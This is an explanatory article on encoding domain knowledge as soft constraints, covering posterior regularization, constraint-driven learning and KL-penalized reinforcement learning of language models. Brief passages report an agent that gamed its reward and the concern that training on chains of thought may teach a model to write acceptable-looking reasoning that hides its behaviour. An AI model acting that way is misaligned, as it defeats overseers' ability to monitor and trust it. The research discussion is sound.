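# Encoding human domain knowledge as soft constraints on how models reason

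## What a soft constraint is and where knowledge can enter a model

In machine learning, a soft constraint is a requirement that a model can violate, but with a penalty. People use soft constraints to give a model knowledge that is not explicit in its training data. Suppose someone is building a program to label each word of a text as a noun, a verb and so on, and has plenty of text but few sentences that a linguist has labeled. Anyone who speaks the language knows that almost every sentence contains a verb, but a program that only looks for patterns in the text may sort the words into groups that have little to do with grammar. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) used this task as its running example. The aim was to push training towards labelings with at least one verb and one noun per sentence, without paying anyone to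 label the sentences.

The alternative is a hard constraint, which a model cannot violate because of how it is built. That would have been awkward here because the tagger that Ganchev and colleagues describe assigns probabilities to each word's label based only on the label just before it. To guarantee a verb, it would have to track, at every word, whether a verb had appeared anywhere else in the sentence, and it would no longer be the same simple model. Some sentences also have no verb ("What a day!"), so a soft constraint is arguably the better fit.

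### Loss, data and hidden variables

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that give a small loss, which is a single number measuring how badly the model does. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of telling cats from dogs. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, and the model maps those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The loss adds up the model's errors on a training set. A separate test set measures how the model does on new pictures, since a model could score perfectly on the training set by memorizing it.

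Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

The cat and dog pictures are labeled data because someone has attached the right answer to each. Unlabeled data is the input alone, such as unsorted pictures or untagged sentences. Labeling takes people time, and much of the appeal of stated knowledge is that it can be used on unlabeled data. For example, one can check a model's answer against the rule "there should be a verb" without having the right answer.

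In unlabeled sentences, the parts of speech are hidden variables, which the model uses to explain the data but which nobody has observed. Given a sentence, the model assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden variables, and these probabilities are its posterior. For "Dogs bark", a half-trained tagger might give "dogs" a 10% chance of being a verb and "bark" a 60% chance. The expected number of verbs is then 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the one verb required. This shortfall is the constraint violation, the amount by which a model's output or inference departs from a stated requirement.

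A requirement on the expected number of verbs does not guarantee that there is one. If the two words' chances of being verbs were 40% and 60%, the expected number would be exactly one and the violation zero. But if the words are treated as independent, there would still be a 24% chance that neither is a verb. Ganchev and colleagues openly accept this looseness to limit the computation required.

Penalizing a posterior also takes a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The common choice is the KL divergence, which for distributions q and p is

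KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

with the sum running over every possible value y. It is zero only when q and p are equal, and it grows large when p gives very little probability to something that is likely under q. It is not symmetric. With q at 50/50 and p at 90/10, KL(q‖p) is about 0.51 (in natural logarithms), while KL(p‖q) is about 0.37. Posterior regularization, the method of Ganchev and colleagues, uses a KL divergence as its penalty.

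### The penalty and its weight

Most soft constraints have the same form:

total loss = data loss + λ × violation.

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily a violation counts relative to errors on the data. In *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to combine knowledge with data, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) write the general version with another term that discourages needlessly complicated models. They also point out that the violation term depends only on the inputs and the model's predictions, so it can be computed on unlabeled data, which the ordinary loss cannot use.

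An example with one parameter, θ, shows what the penalty does. Say that measurements point to θ = 3, while an expert's rule puts θ at 1. Training minimizes

(θ − 3)² + λ(θ − 1)².

At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(θ − 3) + 2λ(θ − 1) = 0, which gives

θ = (3 + λ) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0, the rule has no effect and θ is 3. With λ = 1, θ is 2, halfway between the data and the rule, and with λ = 9 it is 1.2. Gradient descent finds these values gradually. If λ = 1 and θ starts at 3, steps of a tenth of the slope take θ to 2.6, then 2.36, then 2.216, and so on towards 2.

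The remaining violation is θ − 1 = 2/(1 + λ), which is 1 at λ = 1, 0.2 at λ = 9 and 0.02 at λ = 99. It is never zero at a finite weight, because the squared penalty is nearly flat close to θ = 1 and even a modest pull from the data outweighs it there. A penalty on the plain distance, λ|θ − 1|, is equally steep at every distance from the target, and it brings θ to exactly 1 once λ reaches 4.

Whether the pull helps depends on whether the rule is right. Every increase in λ improves the estimate if the true value is 1 and worsens it if the true value is 3. The violation shrinks the same way in both cases.

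To apply a real rule as a soft constraint, someone first has to express it as a numerical penalty with a usable slope. *A Roadmap to Domain Knowledge Integration in Machine Learning* (Das Gupta and Sheng, 2022) collects several ways to do this. If an engineer knows the normal range of a reading, the penalty can be zero inside the range and equal to the distance from the nearest limit outside it. If one quantity should never fall as another rises, the penalty is the size of any predicted fall. Von Rueden and colleagues give the example of water density in a lake, which cannot decrease with depth.

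Logical rules are harder to encode, because "true" and "false" have no gradient. The usual method replaces truth values with the model's probabilities. For the rule "if A, then both B and C", with probabilities a, b and c, one score for the truth of the rule is 1 − a + abc. When A is certain and B and C are each at 50%, the score is 0.25, so the violation is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

### The loss, the architecture and the data

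Knowledge can enter a model through a penalty in the loss, the architecture, the decoder (the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into a final answer), or the data. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of 212 studies on predicting faults in machinery, explains the difference in terms of the set of functions a model could represent. A penalty makes training favor some functions in the set but removes none, so the constraint is soft. An architecture that embodies a law removes the functions that break it, which makes the constraint hard. Extra training examples, such as simulated breakdowns of a machine that rarely breaks down, change only the evidence and impose no constraint.

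The verb rule could enter the model by any of these routes. A designer could penalize the tagger when it labels no word in a sentence as a verb, restrict the decoder to labelings that contain a verb, or add correctly tagged sentences to the training data and let the tagger learn the pattern.

Hard constraints are common even in ordinary models. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) observe that the softmax layer at the end of many classifiers encodes the logical rule that each input belongs to exactly one category. Convolutional networks, long a standard design for images, build in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it shifts across the picture, although most of them respect it only approximately. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) concludes from examples like these that nobody can avoid built-in assumptions and can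 only choose which ones to make. But knowledge built in by hand is not always a hard constraint. An older technique sets a network's starting weights so that it implements a list of rules, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that later training on data may erase those rules.

Designers can also enforce a rule after the network makes a prediction. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes one arrangement in which a logical solver repairs the network's predictions so that they satisfy the rules. A projection step works similarly for numerical outputs, replacing an answer that violates the rules with a nearby one that satisfies them. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) contrasts such methods with physics-informed neural networks, which are penalized for error in a known equation but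 are not guaranteed to satisfy it everywhere.

The lack of a guarantee is sometimes useful. When the data contradict the stated knowledge, a soft constraint allows a compromise, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense note. In the example above, the compromise is θ = 2, whereas a hard constraint would have fixed θ at 1 whatever the measurements were.

### Outputs, hidden variables, explanations and written reasoning

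The final output is the simplest thing to constrain. In a completed sudoku, for example, no digit may repeat within a row, and one can penalize a network according to the probability that its answer breaks such rules. The standard penalty, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. In one set of tests in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), adding it changed the average F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by at most 0.02, but raised the score on sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks, by 0.11 to 0.15. The ordinary loss probably also makes invalid combinations less likely, so the penalty may add less on easier tasks.

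A model can produce a correct output in the wrong way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. No constraint on the agent's score would have exposed the problem while the coin stayed there.

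This is a reason to constrain something closer to how the model reaches its answer. It may be a hidden variable, such as parts of speech, or an explanation, meaning an account of which input features drove the answer. For example, a radiologist may know that the text printed in the corner of an X-ray has no bearing on disease. Training could then penalize a classifier whose answer changes with those pixels.

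In a language model, a soft constraint may apply to the chain of thought, which is the text the model writes as working before its answer. Developers train models to reason this way largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Reward is loss with the sign reversed, so a soft constraint becomes a bonus or a deduction. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, whereas process supervision gives feedback on the steps.

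*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one model with an almost unconstrained chain of thought and another with a constrained one. The first, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct answers and a required layout, but not for the content of its reasoning, because the developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chain of thought was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. On an English task, a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would receive 0.9. R1 could still mix languages, but doing so reduced its reward. The added reward made the text more readable and slightly lowered the model's performance.

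Like unlabeled parts of speech, a model's written reasoning can act as a hidden variable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when the reward depends only on the outcome, training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer. Unlike most hidden variables, the chain of thought is in a language people can read. But it is an incomplete record of the computation behind the answer, so a penalty on the text does not necessarily change the computation as its designer intended.

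### The competing views

Researchers disagree about how to use this kind of knowledge. Some think designers should penalize violations and let the data overrule a rule that fits badly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint and solve the constrained problem, because a fixed penalty lets training sacrifice the requirement for other objectives. Others would leave the knowledge out, citing computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that the field has advanced most when networks were free to find patterns without expert guidance.

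Researchers also disagree about whether to train a language model's written reasoning at all. Supporters think feedback on the steps can make models reason more soundly or more safely, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models to make their chains of thought easier to monitor. Opponents want developers to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought because they fear a model will learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing its behavior. Korbak and colleagues share that worry, but they also think it plausible that some process supervision would improve models enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's behavior from its chain of thought.

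## Constraining a model's inferences with posterior regularization

Training a tagger on unlabeled text aims only to make the text probable, so, as Ganchev and colleagues observe, the tagger's hidden variables may capture correlations that are common but irrelevant. Researchers had often tried to steer taggers indirectly, with clever starting values or ad hoc changes to the training procedure. Posterior regularization lets them specify directly what properties the inferred labels should have.

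The older way to state knowledge was a Bayesian prior, a preference for some parameter values over others before the model sees any data. But the knowledge people have may not match any parameter. The tagger in the running example is a hidden Markov model, with one set of parameters for the probability of each tag given the previous tag and another for the probability of each word given its tag. People know that each word takes few tags. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb but never an adverb. A prior on the word probabilities can only express a different claim, that each tag produces few words, which describes nouns poorly because there are so many of them. A constraint on the posterior can express that each word takes few tags, because it applies to the tags the model infers for the occurrences of a word like "run".

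### The objective

The designer first chooses constraint features, written φ(X, Y), which are numbers computed from the text X and a possible labeling Y. The designer then sets bounds b on their average values. The allowed distributions over labelings form the set

Q = {q : E_q[φ(X, Y)] ≤ b},

where E_q means the average when labelings follow the distribution q. For the verb rule, φ is minus the number of verbs in the sentence and b is −1, because "at least one verb" has to become an upper bound.

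Training then maximizes

J(θ) = L(θ) − min over q in Q of KL(q‖p_θ(Y|X)).

L(θ) is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the observed data. The second term measures how far the model's posterior is from the nearest allowed distribution, and it is zero if the posterior is already in Q. The constraint features are not part of the model, so the finished tagger is as simple as it would have been without them.

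The direction of the KL divergence is justified because it makes supervised learning a special case. If the constraints were so tight that Q held a single labeling Y*, the penalty would equal −log p_θ(Y*|X), the ordinary supervised loss on Y*, so looser constraints act as partial labels.

Q must not be empty, but with many rules it easily could be. Ganchev and colleagues handle this by adding slack. The designer either allows a total violation of up to ε or penalizes each unit of violation by σ. The two versions are equivalent in that for every ε, some σ leads to the same parameters. Even without slack, the constraint on the model is soft, because only the helper distribution q has to satisfy the bounds exactly, while the model is penalized for its distance from q.

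### Finding the nearest allowed distribution

For fixed parameters, the closest member of Q has a simple form. Minimizing KL(q‖p) subject to the bounds means adding λ·(E_q[φ] − b) to the divergence and setting the derivative with respect to each q(Y) to zero. This gives log q(Y) = log p(Y|X) − λ·φ(X, Y) plus a constant, or

q*(Y) = p(Y|X) exp(−λ·φ(X, Y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Each labeling keeps its old probability times a factor that depends on its features. There is one λ for each constraint, and it differs from the penalty weight of the previous section in that the algorithm solves for it.

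To do so, the algorithm maximizes the dual function −b·λ − log Z(λ) over λ ≥ 0. The slope of this function is E_q[φ] − b, which is the current violation, so λ rises as long as q breaks the bound. The dual takes far less work to solve than the original problem because it has only one unknown per constraint. The original has one for every possible labeling, or about 4 × 10²¹ for a 20-word sentence with 12 possible tags per word.

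Suppose the model gives a sentence a probability of 0.4 of having one verb and 0.6 of having none, and the constraint asks for an expected 0.7 verbs. Labelings with a verb gain a factor of e^λ, so the condition is

0.4e^λ / (0.4e^λ + 0.6) = 0.7,

which gives e^λ = 3.5 and λ ≈ 1.25. The scores become 1.4 and 0.6, Z is 2, and q is (0.7, 0.3). The cost is

0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.18 nats

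The dual function gives the same value, 0.7 × 1.25 − log 2 ≈ 0.18 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The constraint now holds in expectation, although labelings with no verb still have 30% of the probability.

Penalizing slack limits how large λ can get. With σ = 1 in this example, λ stops at 1 and the expected number of verbs reaches only 0.64. Any σ above 1.25 brings the expected number to exactly 0.7, so a finite weight is enough to satisfy the constraint fully, as it was for the penalty on plain distance in the previous section.

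### The training loop

The usual way to train a model with hidden variables is expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the posterior over the hidden variables under the current parameters, and the M-step chooses new parameters as if that posterior were true of the data. Posterior regularization changes only the E-step, which passes q* to the M-step in place of the posterior. In the example, the M-step would treat the sentence as having 0.7 verbs instead of 0.4 and shift the parameters to make verbs more likely in such sentences.

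Ganchev and colleagues prove that this loop never lowers J. The new E-step maximizes F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q‖p_θ(Y|X)) over q in Q, and the M-step then raises F further by changing θ. J(θ) is the maximum of F over q in Q, so it cannot fall. The loop may still stop at a local maximum, as in ordinary EM.

Each round requires averages over all labelings under q*, which are feasible to compute only if q* has a simple structure. It does, as long as the features break up in the same way as the model. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of a labeling is a product with one factor for each position. The number of verbs is a sum over positions. The exponential of a sum is a product, so q* is also a product over positions, and the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models still works. The only change is that every verb tag gains a factor of e^λ.

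This is why the rule counts verbs. A feature that equals 1 when the sentence contains any verb would express the knowledge more exactly, but it is not a sum over positions and would cause the same difficulty as a hard constraint.

The constraints shape the model's parameters on the training text and may not hold exactly on new text. A user can repeat the projection at prediction time and read the answer from q*. Ganchev and colleagues found that this generally helped where the constraint made sense for the new data. Repeating the projection is impossible for some tasks because the information behind the constraint exists only for the training set.

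### Word alignment

In word alignment, a program receives a sentence and its translation and has to find which words correspond. The alignment is the hidden variable. Ganchev and colleagues tested two models, IBM Model 1 and a hidden Markov model, which treat each word of the target sentence as the product of one word in the source sentence. Several target words can align to the same source word, and rare source words tend to collect four or five. Because a rare word occurs in few sentences, the model can assign all of that word's translation probability to the words in those sentences without much reducing the likelihood of other sentences, so the wrong alignment has a higher likelihood than the correct one.

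People know that words in a translation mostly correspond one-to-one. In the Hansard corpus, the English and French proceedings of the Canadian parliament, 98% of the links that human annotators marked as sure are one-to-one. A model that allowed only one-to-one alignments would have to sum over all possible matchings, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The bijectivity constraint instead limits the expected number of target words linked to each source word to at most one, which takes little computation to enforce. A second constraint, symmetry, applies to an English-to-French model and a French-to-English model trained together, and requires both to give each link the same expected probability.

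Ganchev and colleagues trained on 100,000 Hansard sentences. With ordinary EM, the entropy of the translation probabilities for a source word averaged 2.0 to 2.6 bits, depending on the translation direction, equivalent to four to six equally likely translations. With the bijectivity constraint, it fell to 0.6 bits, or about one and a half translations. Low entropy doesn't show that a model is right, but both constraints also improved precision and recall on the test set. Bijectivity was more useful in training and symmetry at prediction time. Training with bijectivity worked better than applying it only at prediction time after ordinary training, so the constraint had improved the model's parameters.

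Graça and colleagues ran a wider comparison across six languages, which Ganchev and colleagues summarize. The constrained hidden Markov model always beat the unconstrained one. It also beat IBM Model 4 in 9 of 12 cases, so a simple model with a correct rule usually did better than a considerably more complex model without one.

An alignment could also satisfy the symmetry constraint and still be wrong. In one example sentence, the English word "internal" has no counterpart in the French version. Under the constraint, both models linked it to "le" ("the") when they should have left it unlinked.

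### Parts of speech and grammar

For unsupervised tagging, Ganchev and colleagues used the knowledge that each word takes few tags. For each word, their penalty finds the highest probability the model assigns to each tag across the word's occurrences, then adds up these maxima. If one occurrence of "run" is 90% noun and 10% verb while another is 20% noun and 80% verb, the sum is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If every occurrence is certainly a noun, the sum is 1. The penalty grows when a word takes a new tag but not when it reuses one, which pushes each word towards a small set of tags.

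They compared posterior regularization with ordinary EM and with a Bayesian prior on the parameters, in English, Portuguese and Bulgarian. The learned word groups have no names, so a scorer has to match them to real parts of speech. When several groups could match one part of speech, posterior regularization made consistently and significantly fewer errors than the other two methods. When each part of speech could match only one group, it still beat EM but not always the Bayesian method, partly because it tended to split nouns into four groups.

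The Bayesian method often scored lowest on the sparsity measure itself, yet its tags often carried less information about the true parts of speech than those of plain EM. A model can thus satisfy "few tags per word" with the wrong tags. The rule narrows the possibilities, but the model still has to learn the right tags from the data.

Grammar transfer tested the method with unreliable knowledge. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Good parsers existed for English but not for most other languages, so Ganchev and colleagues parsed the English side of translated texts and carried the links over to Bulgarian and Spanish through word alignments. Many of the transferred links are wrong, because the alignments contain errors and grammars differ. They therefore required only that the expected share of transferred links kept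 in the new parse be at least 90%. If ten links carry over, the parser can drop about one that fits badly.

The baseline built one complete parse for each sentence from the transferred links, filling the gaps at random, and trained on it as if it were correct. The table gives the percentage of words linked to the right parent after training on 10,000 sentences. The first row is the generative parser's best result with no transferred links.

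| Parser and training | Bulgarian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, no transfer | 55.4 | 41.7 |
| Generative, baseline | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Generative, posterior regularization | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| Discriminative, baseline | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Discriminative, posterior regularization | 66.9 | 70.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having the English links at all. Treating them as a soft constraint added between 1.3 and 3.1 points.

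Another experiment shows that an approximately true constraint helps a lot when labeled data is scarce and may hurt slightly when it is plentiful. Ganchev and colleagues trained two models to find noun phrases, one from the words themselves and one from the surrounding words, and required them to agree on unlabeled sentences. With 10 labeled sentences, the constrained version had an F1 score of 78.2, against 73.2 for a single model without the constraint. With 200, both scored 89.6, and with 1,000, the constrained version scored 91.1 against 91.6.

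### Related methods

Generalized expectation criteria, which Gideon Mann and Andrew McCallum introduced in 2007, leave out the helper distribution and penalize the model's own averages:

L(θ) − σ‖E_p[φ(X, Y)] − b‖.

This is closer to what the designer wants, but it takes more computation. The gradient of the penalty depends on the covariance between each constraint feature and each model feature, and computing these covariances usually squares the running time of the inference algorithm. Introducing q separates the two sets of features. An approximation that other researchers devised to speed up Mann and McCallum's method turned out to be posterior regularization with a penalty on slack.

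In 2009, Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein proposed a Bayesian account in which b is a noisy measurement of the features of the true labeling. Training then favors parameters that make labelings that fit the measurement probable. Suppose the words in "Dogs bark" have 40% and 60% chances of being verbs, and the sentence is known from an exact measurement to have one verb. The probability of exactly one verb is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the Bayesian objective adds a penalty of −log 0.52, about 0.65. Generalized expectation and posterior regularization add no penalty, because the expected number of verbs is already one.

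The Bayesian objective is intractable for almost every kind of noise. Ganchev and colleagues show that the other methods are successive approximations to it, and that constraint-driven learning is the one in which q must put all its probability on a single labeling. They do not determine how much accuracy each approximation loses.

### The same formula in language-model training

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually penalize it for drifting from a reference model. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard setup, in which the reference is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. With r(y) for the reward of a text y, p₀ for the reference model and q for the model in training, the goal is to maximize

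E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q‖p₀).

Now define q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting this for p₀ in the KL term cancels the rewards and leaves

β log Z − β KL(q‖q*).

The first part does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each text reweighted by exp(r/β). This is the projection formula of posterior regularization with r/β in place of −λ·φ. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's whole sequence of states.

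*Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) sets out this correspondence. The constraint corresponds to the reward, the current model to the old policy, and q to the new policy. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms also update the old policy after every round. In these, computing the improved policy is the E-step, and fitting the model to samples from it is the M-step. Ordinary language-model training instead keeps the reference fixed and adjusts q directly.

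Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL term does more than stabilize training. It makes the reference model a prior, which training updates on evidence from the reward. Without the term, the best model would keep producing the same highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. They also distinguish two ways to fail: the target q* may not capture what people want, or the trained model may not come close to q*.

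The main practical difference lies in who chooses the strength. Developers usually set β by hand, while posterior regularization solves for λ to meet a bound. In the verb example, a reward of 1 for a verb and β = 0.8 gives almost exactly the same answer as the constraint, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. With a different starting model, the two come apart:

| Starting probability of a verb | After reward with β = 0.8 | After a constraint of at least 0.7 |
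|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A fixed reward pushes too little when the model starts far from the goal and keeps pushing after the model has reached it. The constraint has no further effect once the model satisfies it. But the designer has to know the right bound, which may be harder to justify than a general preference for verbs.

The distinction is not absolute. Hu and colleagues set their constraint weight by hand, and designers also choose the penalty σ in posterior regularization. Some recent work on language models, however, solves for the constraint strength. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reweights a model's outputs by their estimated risk and adjusts a single parameter to control the risk at a chosen level.

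### Constraints on images and text

The original method requires the designer to specify the constraint completely, which is difficult for knowledge such as human anatomy in a photograph. Hu and colleagues used the link to reinforcement learning to learn part of the constraint. Their image model was given a picture of a person and had to generate an image of the same person in a new pose. The constraint required each body part in the generated image to match the same part in the real photograph, and a neural network trained on other images identified the parts.

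Human judges compared three versions of the model on 200 test cases. They ranked the unconstrained model best in 3% of cases, the model with a fixed body-part network in 12%, and the model whose body-part network kept learning in 77%. Both constrained versions used the designers' correct idea, but the fixed network fit the new images poorly. When Hu and colleagues trained the constraint on the model's own output in a sentence gap-filling task, the results were worse than with no constraint. Their method instead trains the constraint to score real examples above generated ones. Human knowledge makes up less of the constraint as more of it is learned from data this way.

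*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies expectation constraints to GPT-2, an early language model. A version trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, and the constraint set a target of 50%. Reaching that target requires weighting biographies of women about 12.5 times as heavily as the rest. Rewarding each biography of a woman would not stop the share from rising past 50%. Khalifa and colleagues instead drew a large sample from the original model, weighted each text by exp(λφ), and adjusted λ until the weighted share reached the target. They then trained a new model to imitate the reweighted distribution.

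The new model wrote about women roughly 36% of the time. The solved λ put the target distribution at or very near 50%, so the shortfall arose mainly in the imitation step, which is the approximation in Korbak, Perez and Buckley's terms. With four constraints at once, the share of biographies about scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20%, against a target of 40%. The share about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%.

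Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with the usual approach of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty, on 17 simpler requirements such as including a given word or sounding positive. The usual approach satisfied the requirements slightly more often, but its training was less stable and its output less varied. When the requirement was very positive text, it produced the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. A constraint on each text doesn't measure variety across texts, so a high rate of compliance can hide this kind of collapse.

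A more recent paper, *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025), treats a model's written advice to itself as the hidden variable. Each model, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drafted an answer, looked at a good reference answer, and named a principle, such as directness, that would improve the draft. It then revised the draft using that principle. If the revision was closer to the reference, the principle and revision became training data. This produced thousands of principles, too many for a person to review, so Ramji et al. wanted a constraint that would confine the model to a short list.

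Posterior regularization supplies the formula, but Ramji and colleagues considered solving for λ too computationally demanding for large neural networks. Instead, they grouped similar principles and replaced each one with the most typical member of its group. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of another model, the three models they trained won 34.9%, 38.8% and 39.9% of comparisons with the constraint, and 33.4%, 38.4% and 40.2% without it. The constraint made the principles easier for people to inspect with almost no loss in performance, but the experiment did not test human knowledge of what makes a good answer, because the model wrote the principles itself.

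*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes training language models to give answers to related questions that are consistent with each other. It lists posterior regularization as one of three ways to do this, alongside a hard constraint and an ordinary penalty.

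## Learning from written rules with constraint-driven learning

Posterior regularization constrains averages, which is awkward for a rule such as "each field appears only once", because that rule is about the single labeling the program outputs. *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) had already proposed applying rules directly to that labeling. In constraint-driven learning, the model uses a list of written rules to help label the unlabeled data, then retrains on those labels. *Structured learning with constrained conditional models* (2012), by the same researchers, gives a fuller account with more experiments.

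One task was to split a bibliographic citation into fields such as author, title and date. In one example, the author is Lars Ole Andersen and the title is "Program analysis and specialization for the C programming language". A hidden Markov model trained on 30 labeled citations extended the author field through "Program analysis and" and labeled only "specialization for the" as the title. It then labeled "C" as an editor and "programming language" as a book title. People who read citations know that fields change at punctuation marks. With that rule added, the same model labeled the citation correctly.

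### Scoring a labeling

A constrained conditional model gives each candidate labeling y of a text x the score

score(x, y) = w·Φ(x, y) − Σ ρ_k d_k(x, y),

with the sum running over the rules, and outputs the labeling with the highest score. Φ lists simple features, such as whether the word "University" has the label "institution", and w holds their learned weights. For a hidden Markov model, w·Φ is the log-probability of the text and labels together. The count d_k is the number of words at which y breaks rule k, and ρ_k is that rule's penalty weight. An infinite ρ_k makes the rule a hard constraint.

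Labeled data set the penalty weights. If the correct labels break rule k at a share P_k of all words, then

ρ_k = log[(1 − P_k) / P_k].

If the correct labels break a rule at one word in 100, the rule gets a weight of log 99, or about 4.6. The weight rises to 6.9 if they break it at one word in 1,000, and it is infinite if they never break it in the labeled data.

The faulty labeling of the Andersen citation changes field between two ordinary words four times. Each violation has a weight of 4.6, so together they lower its score by 18.4. The correct labeling breaks no rule, so it scores higher unless the hidden Markov model assigns it a probability more than 99⁴ (about 96 million) times lower than that of the faulty one.

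The rules add almost no computation to training, which still consists of counting. They make prediction harder because, as with the verb rule, the usual algorithm for hidden Markov models cannot keep track of distant labels. Chang and colleagues used beam search, which builds labelings word by word and keeps only the most promising partial ones. Beam search can miss the best labeling, but they found it worked very well in practice.

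### The learning loop

Constraint-driven learning repeats a short cycle:

1. Train on the few labeled examples to get starting weights (w₀, ρ₀).
2. Find the highest-scoring labeling of every unlabeled text, with the rules applied.
3. Train new weights on those labelings as if they were correct.
4. Mix the two sets of weights, γ(w₀, ρ₀) + (1 − γ)(w, ρ), and go back to step 2.

Chang and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and ran five rounds. The mixing keeps the model close to what it learned from the real labels, because a model trained on its own mistakes can get worse. The rules reduce those mistakes. Without the punctuation rule, the Andersen citation would have entered step 3 as evidence that "C" is an editor.

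Without rules, the loop becomes hard EM, a variant of expectation-maximization (EM) that uses only the best labeling of each text instead of weighing all possible labelings. In the experiments with five labeled examples, ordinary EM lost accuracy over successive rounds, hard EM stayed roughly level, and the version with rules did much better than either.

Chang and colleagues wrote 12 rules for citations. Three concern the whole citation: it starts with an author or editor, each field appears at most once and in one piece, and fields change only at punctuation. Most of the others tie particular words or numbers to fields. For example, "pp." belongs to the page numbers, and a four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 is a date. They wrote 13 similar rules for a harder task, finding fields such as rent and neighborhood in Craigslist ads for apartments around San Francisco.

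The table gives the percentage of words labeled correctly in 100 test texts, averaged over five random choices of labeled examples. The last two columns show the results with 1,000 unlabeled texts added.

| Task and number of labeled texts | Labels only | Labels and rules | Labels and unlabeled texts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, 5 | 58.48 | 71.64 | 64.55 | 77.65 |
| Citations, 20 | 70.78 | 81.15 | 75.35 | 85.11 |
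| Citations, 300 | 86.69 | 93.92 | 87.89 | 94.32 |
| Advertisements, 5 | 53.90 | 61.16 | 60.75 | 70.79 |
| Advertisements, 20 | 67.69 | 72.64 | 71.36 | 77.56 |
| Advertisements, 100 | 76.29 | 80.80 | 77.38 | 82.00 |

A dozen rules took the place of many labeled examples. With the rules and unlabeled texts, 20 labeled advertisements gave better results than 100 labeled advertisements alone, and 20 labeled citations came within two points of the result from 300.

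The rules also kept improving accuracy as the number of labeled citations grew, unlike the agreement constraint that Ganchev and colleagues tested on noun phrases. With 300 labeled citations, unlabeled texts added about one point and the rules added about seven. This is probably because a hidden Markov model cannot represent the rules, however much data it is trained on. Even when Chang and colleagues included the test citations in the training data, the model labeled only 95.63% of the words in those citations correctly. Applying the rules raised that to 99.22%.

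The rules helped during training as well as at prediction time. On the advertisements, a model trained in the loop did better than the ordinary one even with the rules switched off for testing, so some of the knowledge in the rules had passed into its weights.

Constraint-driven learning's results are close to those of a relative of posterior regularization. On citations with 5, 20 and 300 labels, it scored 77.65%, 85.11% and 94.32%, while Bellare, Druck and McCallum had reported 74.6%, 85.1% and 94.3% for the related method. They used a stronger underlying model and a slightly different test split, so the comparison doesn't show whether committing to one labeling is better than constraining averages.

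### Soft rules, hard rules and single rules

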